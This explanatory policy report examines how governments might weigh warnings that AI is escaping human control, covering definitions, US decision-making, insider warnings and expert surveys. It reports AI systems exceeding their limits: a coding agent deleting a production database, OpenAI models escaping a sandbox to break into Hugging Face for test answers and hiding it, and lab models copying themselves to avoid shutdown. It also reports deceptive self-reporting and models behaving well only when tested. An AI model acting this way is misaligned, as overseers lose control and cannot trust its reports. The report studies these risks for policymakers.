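# How governments might respond to warnings that AI is escaping human control

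## What does it mean for AI to threaten human control, and who would decide?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Some prominent AI scientists warn that this could happen with the advanced systems companies are now building, and that in the worst cases humans would no longer control their own future. Other scientists think the danger is remote or badly described. A government that received such a warning about a particular system would have to decide whether to believe it and what to do, quite possibly before anyone could prove the warning right or wrong.

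The scientists fear the loss of human primacy, the condition in which humans, not AI systems, hold the decisive power over what happens in the world. A company can lose control of a program for an afternoon without ending human primacy. People could also lose primacy without any single system escaping, if over many years they handed so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, classes that slow dependence as "accidental" loss of control and reserves "adversarial" for cases where a system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. A warning urgent enough to call a cabinet meeting would more likely concern an adversarial case. The system in such a case is usually called a rogue AI, meaning one that is responsible for a loss of control and acts outside the authority of any person or state.

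Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary enough that experts can disagree about whether a given model qualifies. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. However, the US government now uses "super intelligence" as its ordinary term for any AI, a label that some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. A federal document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

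### Degrees of loss of control

Officials will find conflicting definitions of "loss of control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international panel of experts, uses a much narrower definition, under which AI systems must "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied both definitions to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers this case, but the panel's does not, because people easily regained control.

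Their playbook for policymakers therefore sorts cases by degree, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The lowest degree is deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, as with the deleted database. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a fictional example called CyberChain Reaction, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

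To decide where the lines should fall, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but could estimate the damage in dollars for only 12. They classed eight of the 12 as bounded and four as strict. They separate deviation from these two categories at about $1.4 billion in losses, the inflation-adjusted level at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They do not regard deviation as true loss of control, largely because none of the 12 scenarios fell below that line. That reason seems rather weak, since people who write about AI catastrophes have little cause to describe small mishaps. The two scales are also less independent than they look, because the researchers use the same dollar estimate for both.

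Still, the degrees are useful in practice. If a company reports that it has lost control of a model, officials might think of a deleted database or a global catastrophe, and the right response depends heavily on which it is. But the degrees can be hard to separate. Stix and colleagues warn that a small deviation may be an early sign of something worse, and that control can be lost too gradually for anyone to identify when it happened.

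### Misuse and malfunction

When people misuse AI, they control it, and the harm follows from what they want. This is true of a criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack, and of a foreign spy service that steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats the theft of weights, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons, as different emergencies from an AI that escapes its developer. The difference matters because governments have long experience of threatening, arresting and bargaining with people, and it is unclear how much of that would work on a rogue AI. Attribution, or finding out who or what caused an incident, is therefore one of the first jobs in a crisis. It may also be one of the hardest, since a victim might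 see little difference between a hacking campaign by a rogue AI and one by a foreign state using AI.

In an ordinary malfunction, the system does something wrong and its operators switch it off or repair it. Control is lost when nobody can reliably stop the system, whatever the cause. Stix and colleagues expect that misalignment, roughly a mismatch between a system's goals and those its developers intended, could set off a loss of control, but so could a plain fault in a system with wide access to important infrastructure. Misuse can also turn into loss of control, because a thief who steals a powerful model may be no better at controlling it than its developer was.

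### What AI can do in late 2026

The strongest models now work as agents. They take a goal, plan the steps, write and run software, and operate other programs with little supervision, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Developers also hold stronger models than they release. Anthropic's Fable, which went on wide release in June 2026, is a limited version of a more advanced model called Mythos, which the company tightly restricts because of cybersecurity fears, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). An official who tries out a public chatbot may therefore be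 looking at a weaker system than the one in the warning.

### Who would be in the room

In the United States, the president would make the largest decisions, advised mainly through the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council (NSC). Under the Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), the NSC's members include the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence, energy and the Treasury, the attorney general and the White House chief of staff. The national security adviser chairs the Principals Committee and decides its agenda and who attends. Other members can propose items, but the adviser would normally have to agree before the committee discussed a warning about AI.

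The committee can settle a matter itself only if every voting attendee agrees or abstains. A single formal objection sends the question to the full NSC, which the president chairs. A disputed theory about an AI system seems likely to draw an objection.

The director of national intelligence, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attend as advisers without a vote. So the people who would bring much of the secret evidence can argue from it but cannot block a decision. The secretary of commerce is not on the membership list and would come by invitation, even though the government's specialist AI testers work in the Commerce Department. (The list does include the director of pandemic preparedness. AI has no equivalent.)

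Those testers belong to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, as NIST, its parent institute, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also leads a taskforce with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service.

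The US centre for AI safety is small for such a large job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money. In a crisis, the president's staff may well listen sooner to testers they already know.

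In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four heads include the director of national intelligence, but Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International noted in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It is unclear how the force would share the work with the Principals Committee in an emergency.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have no seat on any of these committees. But they have the model and the records of what it did, and they employ most of the people who understand it, so someone would have to contact them.

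In Britain, the prime minister chairs a National Security Council of senior ministers. An emergency would probably go to the crisis committee, COBR. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyberattacks.

### How a warning arrives

The most direct way for a warning to reach officials is a briefing from the developer. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research institute RAND, found that companies run most of the tests and monitoring that could reveal a problem, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Officials have to allow for the company's motives to understate or exaggerate the danger, since a frightening briefing may bring restrictions on its product but may also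 advertise how powerful the product is.

A government test gives officials evidence that they produced or helped to produce. In 2026 US intelligence agencies and Anthropic tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. An official told Finley that the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. But Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The public had no way to tell whether the model had broken in or only found vulnerabilities. A test like this shows what a model can do when people ask it to, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do unasked.

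Warnings also come from people who leave AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Less famous employees may find it harder to be heard. In a scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote to test the government's readiness, worried staff at an AI company do not know whom to alert or when an official would take them seriously. The remedies Wasil and colleagues propose include a hotline with trained staff and regular government interviews with company employees. Somani and colleagues also want legal protection for whistleblowers. Even with these measures, someone who resigns may have no documents to support their judgement.

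A warning can also come from an incident. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that its systems were not compromised. The Super Intelligence Force then declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, but it named no penalties for failing to do so, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). This incident was mild, a deviation at most. But the report came from the developer, months after the first application, which suggests that an incident may not give officials a source independent of the company.

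### Why the decision is hard

Much of the evidence is private. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI tests models in classified settings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September the White House had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August. There are good reasons for secrecy, since spies could use a list of weaknesses in government computers. But it prevents most independent scientists from checking claims based on this evidence, and an official may hear two eminent experts disagree when only one of them has seen the data.

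Scientists also disagree about the theory. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost nothing to better than even, and they have not settled what "control" means. Officials warned of a missile launch, by contrast, already agree that missiles exist. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, 2026) argues that the concept rests on "surprisingly weak foundations" because people who discuss it at length seldom say what control is. It proposes tying control to setting and achieving goals, and on that view humans can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence. The dispute affects how officials should read the evidence. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the dangerous model mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, and its evaluators believe they could not tell if it were lying, so good behaviour would fit both the reassuring theory and the frightening one.

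Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials might have to set one during the same hours in which they needed to apply it. Waiting for better evidence, though usually sensible, could use up the time in which acting would help.

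Finally, one of the two possible mistakes could do far more harm than the other. A false alarm, acting on a warning that is false, could cost a company billions, hand a lead to a foreign rival and make the next warning harder to believe. A miss, failing to act on a warning that is true, could at the strict end of the scale lead to human extinction. But the size of the worst case isn't enough reason to act on every warning. If it were, even the flimsiest claim would justify action as long as the outcome it predicted was terrible enough. Some responses, such as attacking another country's data centres, could also start a war, which would make a false alarm catastrophic too.

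## What are AI scientists warning of, and how far do they agree?

Scientists who warn that people could lose control of AI mostly rely on one argument. It has four premises:

1. AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI, and so become far more capable in a short time.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, or check what goals it has.
3. A system with other goals would have a reason to resist correction, since people who corrected it would stop it from achieving them.
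4. A capable enough system could resist successfully.

If all four are true, a total and permanent loss of control is a real possibility. None of them requires an AI to be conscious or to dislike people. Shulman (2026), in *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity*, retells a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine instructed only to make as many paper clips as possible. Without any ill will, it turns everything on the planet, including people, into paper clips.

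### Which premises have evidence

According to R&D World, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have suggested that AI may soon build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. They point out that models already write production code and help to train new models. It is much less clear that AI can do the rest of the work, such as deciding which ideas are worth trying. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies. In each, researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers they produced, according to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.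 Two papers is a tiny sample, and OpenAI has since released a stronger model. Still, the claim that AI will soon take over AI research is a forecast, with good evidence only for the early stages.

The premise about goals has the most evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to find ways to keep superintelligent systems aligned with their developers' intentions, but Shulman reports that neither has a dependable method. The breaches that the two companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 show that current models already break rules their developers meant them to follow. OpenAI was testing some of its models on a set of hacking problems inside a sandbox, a computing environment with very limited internet access. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach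 the internet, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which they had concluded might hold the answers to the test. They were loose for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026). Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other companies' systems, though in those cases a contractor had mistakenly given the models internet access.

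The premise that an AI would resist correction rests partly on logic. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so systems with very different goals might all try to avoid shutdown. There is also some evidence from laboratory tests, in which models have tried to copy themselves onto other servers to escape a shutdown. But researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The Hugging Face case is also ambiguous. The agents tried to hide what they had done, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks they were only trying to complete the task people had given them, by a route nobody had foreseen. On his reading, the agents ignored their limits but had no separate goal of their own to protect.

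The premise that a capable system could win is almost entirely a forecast. The hacks show that models can break into real companies, but overpowering a government would be much harder. Researchers have imagined an AI that secretly spreads a biological weapon before triggering it, or that manipulates two nuclear-armed states into war. Nobody can fully test this premise, because doing so would mean letting the catastrophe happen. Officials will therefore have to judge it without direct evidence, even if the evidence for the other three premises becomes strong.

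### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

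Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that he did not call the safety work at either company fake. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure would force it to cut corners later. He also thought that preventing a global race might eventually take extraordinary measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to CTech's *“Gambling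 with our lives”: Anthropic researcher quits over race to superintelligence*.

The incidents he cited as signs of danger were the recent hacks, which the companies had already disclosed. So officials learned something from his resignation about what insiders believe, but very little new about what AI systems do.

The replies from people who had not resigned were probably more important. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the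 next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him saying that more senior employees are generally more worried. Marks said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the main technique for training chatbots on human feedback, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reported that he also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A Pentagon official, by contrast, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom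 loop".

Christiano was then joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is also a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and the foundation announced that his work there would exclude all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest, but it also means the centre can't use one of its best-qualified people for the work it would most need him for in a crisis.

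These claims differ, though they sound alike. Coxon described what other people believe. Hubinger gave a probability for the death of every human. Marks included outcomes about as bad as extinction and gave no number. Christiano discussed losing control and said that "most people could die" as a result. An official who heard that "the scientists agree" would need to ask which of these claims they agree on.

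Nearly three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI gave officials a different kind of evidence when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch for the model, which would have done more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope that people had authorised and the other of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

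Executives at both companies have argued that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, but the tests caught the problem and the company gave up a launch because of it, as the system is meant to work. How reassuring this is depends on whether the tests can be trusted. Coxon told Axios that models now know when they are being tested and think about it. If so, a model could pass by behaving well only when it suspected a test.

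### What the companies' employees asked for

The September warnings followed a more moderate collective statement. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, on the grounds that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The statement doesn't call for a pause, mention extinction or give a probability.

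Along with staff, the signers included company leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A copy of the list that a user called akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter of the signers were anonymous.

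The signers of this short text disagreed considerably in their published comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The list is good evidence that worry about control is common inside the companies, but weak evidence that the signers accept all four premises.

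### The researchers who disagree

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are perhaps the most useful dissenters for an official, because they don't dismiss the technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check, as in much of mathematics and programming, and what it can do on open-ended work such as research. They plan to test regularly for recursive self-improvement, and their first results suggest that it has not arrived.

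They also doubt that a more capable AI would quickly transform the world, because people and organisations change slowly. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate species. The slow pace of change is a good reason to doubt predictions of instant prosperity, but it seems a weaker reason to doubt that a rogue AI could do great harm, since a rogue AI wouldn't have to follow procedures such as clinical trials. They answer that alignment should be only one of many defences, and that society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected, should become central.

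Lambert disputes how fast AI will improve itself. He expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which AI helps greatly with some parts of research while human decisions, limited computing resources and the models' own weaknesses hold back the rest. He thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters are worth discussing, but that complete extinction is too improbable to be. He partly agrees with Coxon about the companies, which he thinks don't watch their models closely enough. In some cases, OpenAI did not learn of the hacks for weeks.

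One reader replied to him that the Hugging Face break-in showed a substantial risk of losing control even without recursive self-improvement. This seems right. If AI research is never automated, the danger would arrive more slowly and people would have more time to notice it, but the other three premises could still be true.

Others reject the discussion more completely. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and has served as marketing since 1956. She may be right, but a warning about a particular model that broke into a particular company doesn't depend on whether the term is coherent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months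 away. That forecast was wrong, and officials should trust similar forecasts less because of it. But Lambert concedes that many of the same insiders have been "right again and again" about what AI would be able to do.

### How likely do they think it is?

Surveys are a better guide to what scientists think than the statements of those who choose to speak out, though their questions differ so much that their results are hard to compare. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers. According to Nolan, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10 percent. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Either the wording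 changed people's answers or different people answered the two questions, so the difference between the figures doesn't mean much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. It asked respondents to answer separately for slow AI progress up to 2030, where AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The published summary gives medians but no sample size.

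| Who | Date | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Machine learning researchers, median | 2022 | Extinction or similarly severe outcome from AI | Not stated | 5% |
| AI experts, median | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
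| AI experts, median | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Hubinger's estimate is far above the median expert's. He gives a higher probability to a worse event within a shorter period, even though the experts' figures include misuse of AI by people as well as loss of control. The median expert still gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Most specialists seem to expect serious accidents and to consider the end of humanity unlikely but not negligible.

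Hubinger's number is a judgement that expresses how strongly he believes something, and it can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain on hundreds of different days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but nobody has built a superintelligence before. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't show he was wrong. People who give the same number also may not have reached it independently. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent "seems a not unreasonable estimate", he was responding to a figure already in the news, so the two estimates shouldn't be counted as independent.

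Informed people reach very different conclusions partly because moderate disagreements about each premise compound. If someone gives each of the four premises a 60 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 13 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). At 80 percent each it would be 41 percent, and at 30 percent each it would be less than 1 percent, about a fiftyfold difference. (This is a simplification, since control could be lost in other ways too.) An official would therefore learn more by asking a scientist which premise they doubt, and why, than by asking for the final number.

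### What could bias the scientists

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour large, established companies. The suspicion is reasonable, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public when the September warnings appeared, but it fits some of the speakers better than others. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and said that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his post accused OpenAI of irresponsibility, which was unlikely to raise their price. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem, which would not obviously help a share sale.

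There are also less obvious pressures to overstate the risk. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and their careers then depend on the problem being important. Lambert thinks staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement of technical progress.

Other incentives discourage employees from speaking out. They receive part of their pay in shares, which could lose value if their warnings led to restrictions. Someone who believes their work might kill everyone also has to explain why they keep doing it, and believing that the risk is small would be more comfortable. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate what insiders believe, but outsiders have no good way to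 check.

The dissenters have interests too. Lambert supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and he expects severe restrictions on them if someone uses one for a serious attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out their position while announcing a new research organisation built around it. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't make Hubinger's wrong. Knowing a scientist's incentives helps officials most when they have to take the scientist's word for something, such as what an unreleased model did in a private test.

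## How do national security officials weigh the warnings?

Many American national security practitioners think people could lose control of AI, though they worry more about what hostile people could do with it. The best public evidence comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Of these, 87 percent had served or were serving in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors on the National Security Council staff.

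IST found respondents through its professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. It sent 350 invitations and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute funded the work. In 2025, this advocacy group published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The funder's views may have affected who took part. People who dismiss the possibility of AI catastrophe have little reason to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that their sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI important, and 85 percent of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs.

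### What the practitioners expect

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% of respondents said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
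| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said below 1% |
| What chance of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The median forecast was that AGI would arrive during the next presidential term. But 17 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, for example by naming a later year for a 10 percent chance of AGI than for a 50 percent chance. IST kept their middle estimates. Some practitioners may not be used to expressing uncertainty as probabilities, so the overall pattern of answers deserves more weight than the exact figures.

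The typical respondent gave a one in three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most gave a much lower chance, usually 1 to 5 percent, of a catastrophe by 2050. These answers are consistent if respondents were mostly imagining a loss of control that people would eventually contain. They are harder to reconcile if the question meant a permanent loss, which is how the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes it. The practitioners also don't seem more alarmed than AI specialists. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a similar range, 1 to 5 percent, for a catastrophe by 2050 with about eighty times as many deaths.

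IST's publicity has muddled the result on control. According to the press release, 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33 percent was the median probability that respondents gave. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. But their answers varied widely, so an official who heard only the launch would wrongly believe that they agreed.

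IST asked whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, and respondents split evenly, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, treat this as a disagreement about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. That is a different question, because people might see AGI approaching in steadily improving test results and still miss the moment when a system escaped.

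In an optional section on cybersecurity, which 42 people answered, IST asked whether operators could regain control of an AI that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, and 28 percent were somewhat confident. Almost half said it depended entirely on how the system was built, while 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Several respondents to the wider survey wrote that the government has no framework for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. One expected that "there will be signals" but doubted that officials would be ready for what followed.

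### More risk than they would accept

In IST's survey, 61 percent of those who answered both of two questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should tolerate. The questions were how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and how high a probability society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents chose a range for each, such as below 1 percent, and the researchers compared the two ranges.

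Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine chose the same range for both, and 22 put the risk lower. The 61 percent combines the first two groups, a total of 34 people, or less than a third of everyone who took the survey. The nine might think the risk is slightly above or slightly below their limit. Those who clearly put the risk above their limit make up 45 percent of the 56, although a heading in the IST report describes them as "most experts".

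The result also reflects low tolerance for risk as much as high estimates of it. The largest group would accept less than a 1 percent chance, so a respondent who put the risk at 2 percent could be over their limit. Such a low limit is reasonable, since a 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths works out at 100,000 deaths on average, but a respondent can exceed it without expecting a catastrophe. The catastrophe could presumably also come from misuse, so the 61 percent doesn't measure concern about loss of control in particular.

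Even so, a fair number of experienced practitioners seem to think their country is taking too much risk. Some of their other answers also suggest caution. Only 10 percent would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are building. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. They were more evenly divided on whether to favor speed or safety in developing AI generally: 32 percent leaned towards safety, 29 percent towards speed, and 38 percent wanted a balance. Asked what would best prevent an AI catastrophe, they rated testing highest and international coordination lowest.

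These results don't show how common such views are across the government or in other countries, because IST did not draw a random sample and every respondent was based in the United States. IST also did not publish separate results for current officials, who may feel less free to worry about a policy they have to carry out. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Tkeshelashvili thinks the summer's incidents would have affected the answers. IST did not ask respondents what they would do about a warning about a particular model, so simulated crises are better evidence of that.

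### The "doom loop"

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, was much more sceptical. On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction, Michael told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he connected the reaction to fears of data centres and change, which had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation across the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms.

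The remark about fear may explain why so many people shared Coxon's post, but it doesn't show whether the warning was true. The market argument is stronger. Companies don't want to sell models that disobey their customers, and OpenAI's decision later that month to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this. But markets usually correct mistakes after the damage is done, when customers leave or victims sue, which is too late if the damage is permanent. Coxon also blamed competitive pressure for the danger.

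In his reported remarks, Michael didn't dispute any of the four premises behind the scientists' argument. He may have technical reasons he didn't give in a short speech. His incentives matter too, as the scientists' do. He leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, and he helped lead its failed negotiations with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

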